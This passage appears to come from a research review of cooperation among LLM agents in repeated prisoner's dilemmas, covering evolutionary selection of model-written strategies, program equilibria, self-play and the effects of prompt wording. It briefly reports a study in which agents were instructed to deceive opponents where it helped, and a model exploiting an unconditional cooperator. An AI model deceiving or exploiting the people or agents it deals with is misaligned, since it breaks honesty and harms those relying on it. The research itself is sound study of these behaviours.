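Agents can also write a complete strategy before the game starts, as in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis and colleagues, 2025). *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into computer programs. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds.

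Selection then acted on populations of 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that kind for every match. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to pass on their attitude. This continued until all the agents had the same one. When the three attitudes were equally common at the start, the aggressive one took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude in the other two.

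Because the attitudes vary and are copied, r is well defined here and can be estimated from the published cooperation rates. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies helped one another in every round but helped aggressive strategies in only 2.6 per cent of rounds. Aggressive strategies helped cooperative ones in 2.5 per cent of rounds and one another in 0.6 per cent. If both attitudes are equally common in a large population with random partners, cooperative agents both receive and give about 50 percentage points more help than aggressive agents. This makes r almost exactly 1, and the same calculation gives nearly the same result for the other three models.

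This assortment comes from the programs' responses to their opponents. In matches of 1,000 rounds, an aggressive opponent can exploit a retaliating program only briefly. The experiment didn't test what would happen without repetition. When 10 per cent of actions were reversed to simulate mistakes, the aggressive attitude took over in 14 to 40 per cent of runs, so most of the cooperators' advantage disappeared for some models.

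Zúñiga Bolívar also notes that a later study of hundreds of agents by Willis and colleagues found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the population. The size of the population or the way strategies spread might explain the difference.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let agents write programs that could read the opponent's code, as in a program equilibrium. Pairs of agents using the model Kimi-K2 wrote a program for each of ten successive matches, and could see the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. These matches involved no selection, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied evolving populations of agents with the three aims,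 and report that these populations reached approximate program equilibria.

They first checked whether models can understand such code. Twelve models predicted whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. However, the test counts both tit-for-tat and unconditional helping as cooperative, so a model can pass without being able to identify which programs it could exploit.

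### Playing against a copy

In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, models sometimes played against copies of themselves, though the prompt described the partner only as "another player". Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models defected even against their own copies, so the copies behaved alike without cooperating.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested whether information about similarity changes this. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time without this information, and its effect varied greatly between models. Models responded fairly predictably to changes in the payoffs, but some cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities.

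The experiment varied what agents knew about their partner, but it didn't select or copy agents. It can therefore help show whether a model treats its own choice as evidence about a similar partner's choice, but not whether such a model would spread. A model that cooperates only when the prompt mentions similarity could also lose to an opponent that falsely claims to be similar.

### Habits, familiar games and wording

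Cooperation between agents may come from their training instead of any mechanism in the experiment. Shuffling partners is one way to find out. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56 per cent of decisions with fixed partners but in only 29 per cent when partners changed. The models responded differently:

| | Fixed partners | Shuffled partners |
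|---|---|---|
| **People** | 56% | 29% |
| **Qwen** | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemma** | 93% | 88% |
| **Phi** | 28% | 50% |

If direct reciprocity had sustained the models' cooperation, shuffling should have reduced it sharply, as it did among people. A general habit of cooperating, perhaps from training that rewards helpful answers, fits the behaviour of Qwen and Gemma better. The newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment lack such a habit in one-shot games, at least when they are prompted to maximise their own points.

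These habits also differ between companies and between generations of models, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst in Vallinder and Hughes's populations, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four models, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which entered models in evolutionary tournaments alongside classic strategies, also found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive, according to Zúñiga Bolívar.

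Models' training data also includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognise the game and repeat standard advice. Leaving out its name helps only partly, because they may also recognise the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity helped their agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but the agents did even better in the trust game under repetition and both kinds of reputation.

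*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) offers evidence that models don't simply repeat advice. It followed a small DeepSeek model that wasn't told the name of the game, and estimated the model's belief about its opponent's type after each sentence of reasoning. In one game against an unconditional cooperator, the probability of defection rose sharply once the model had identified its opponent, the kind of response that makes unconditional cooperators vulnerable.

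The wording of the prompt can change the outcome of selection even when the model and the payoffs stay the same. In one of Zúñiga Bolívar's conditions, eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its strategies in response to a prompt about game theory, the aggressive attitude took over in 24 per cent of runs. When the prompt described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, it took over in 65 per cent. Researchers who use only one prompt could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the mechanism.

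Groups of language-model agents can cooperate at the same rate as groups of people while following different decision rules. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents using a Llama 4 model played a repeated dilemma on a network. Their overall cooperation rate matched that in an experiment with people, declining early and then levelling off. But individual agents and people responded differently to the number of neighbours who had cooperated.
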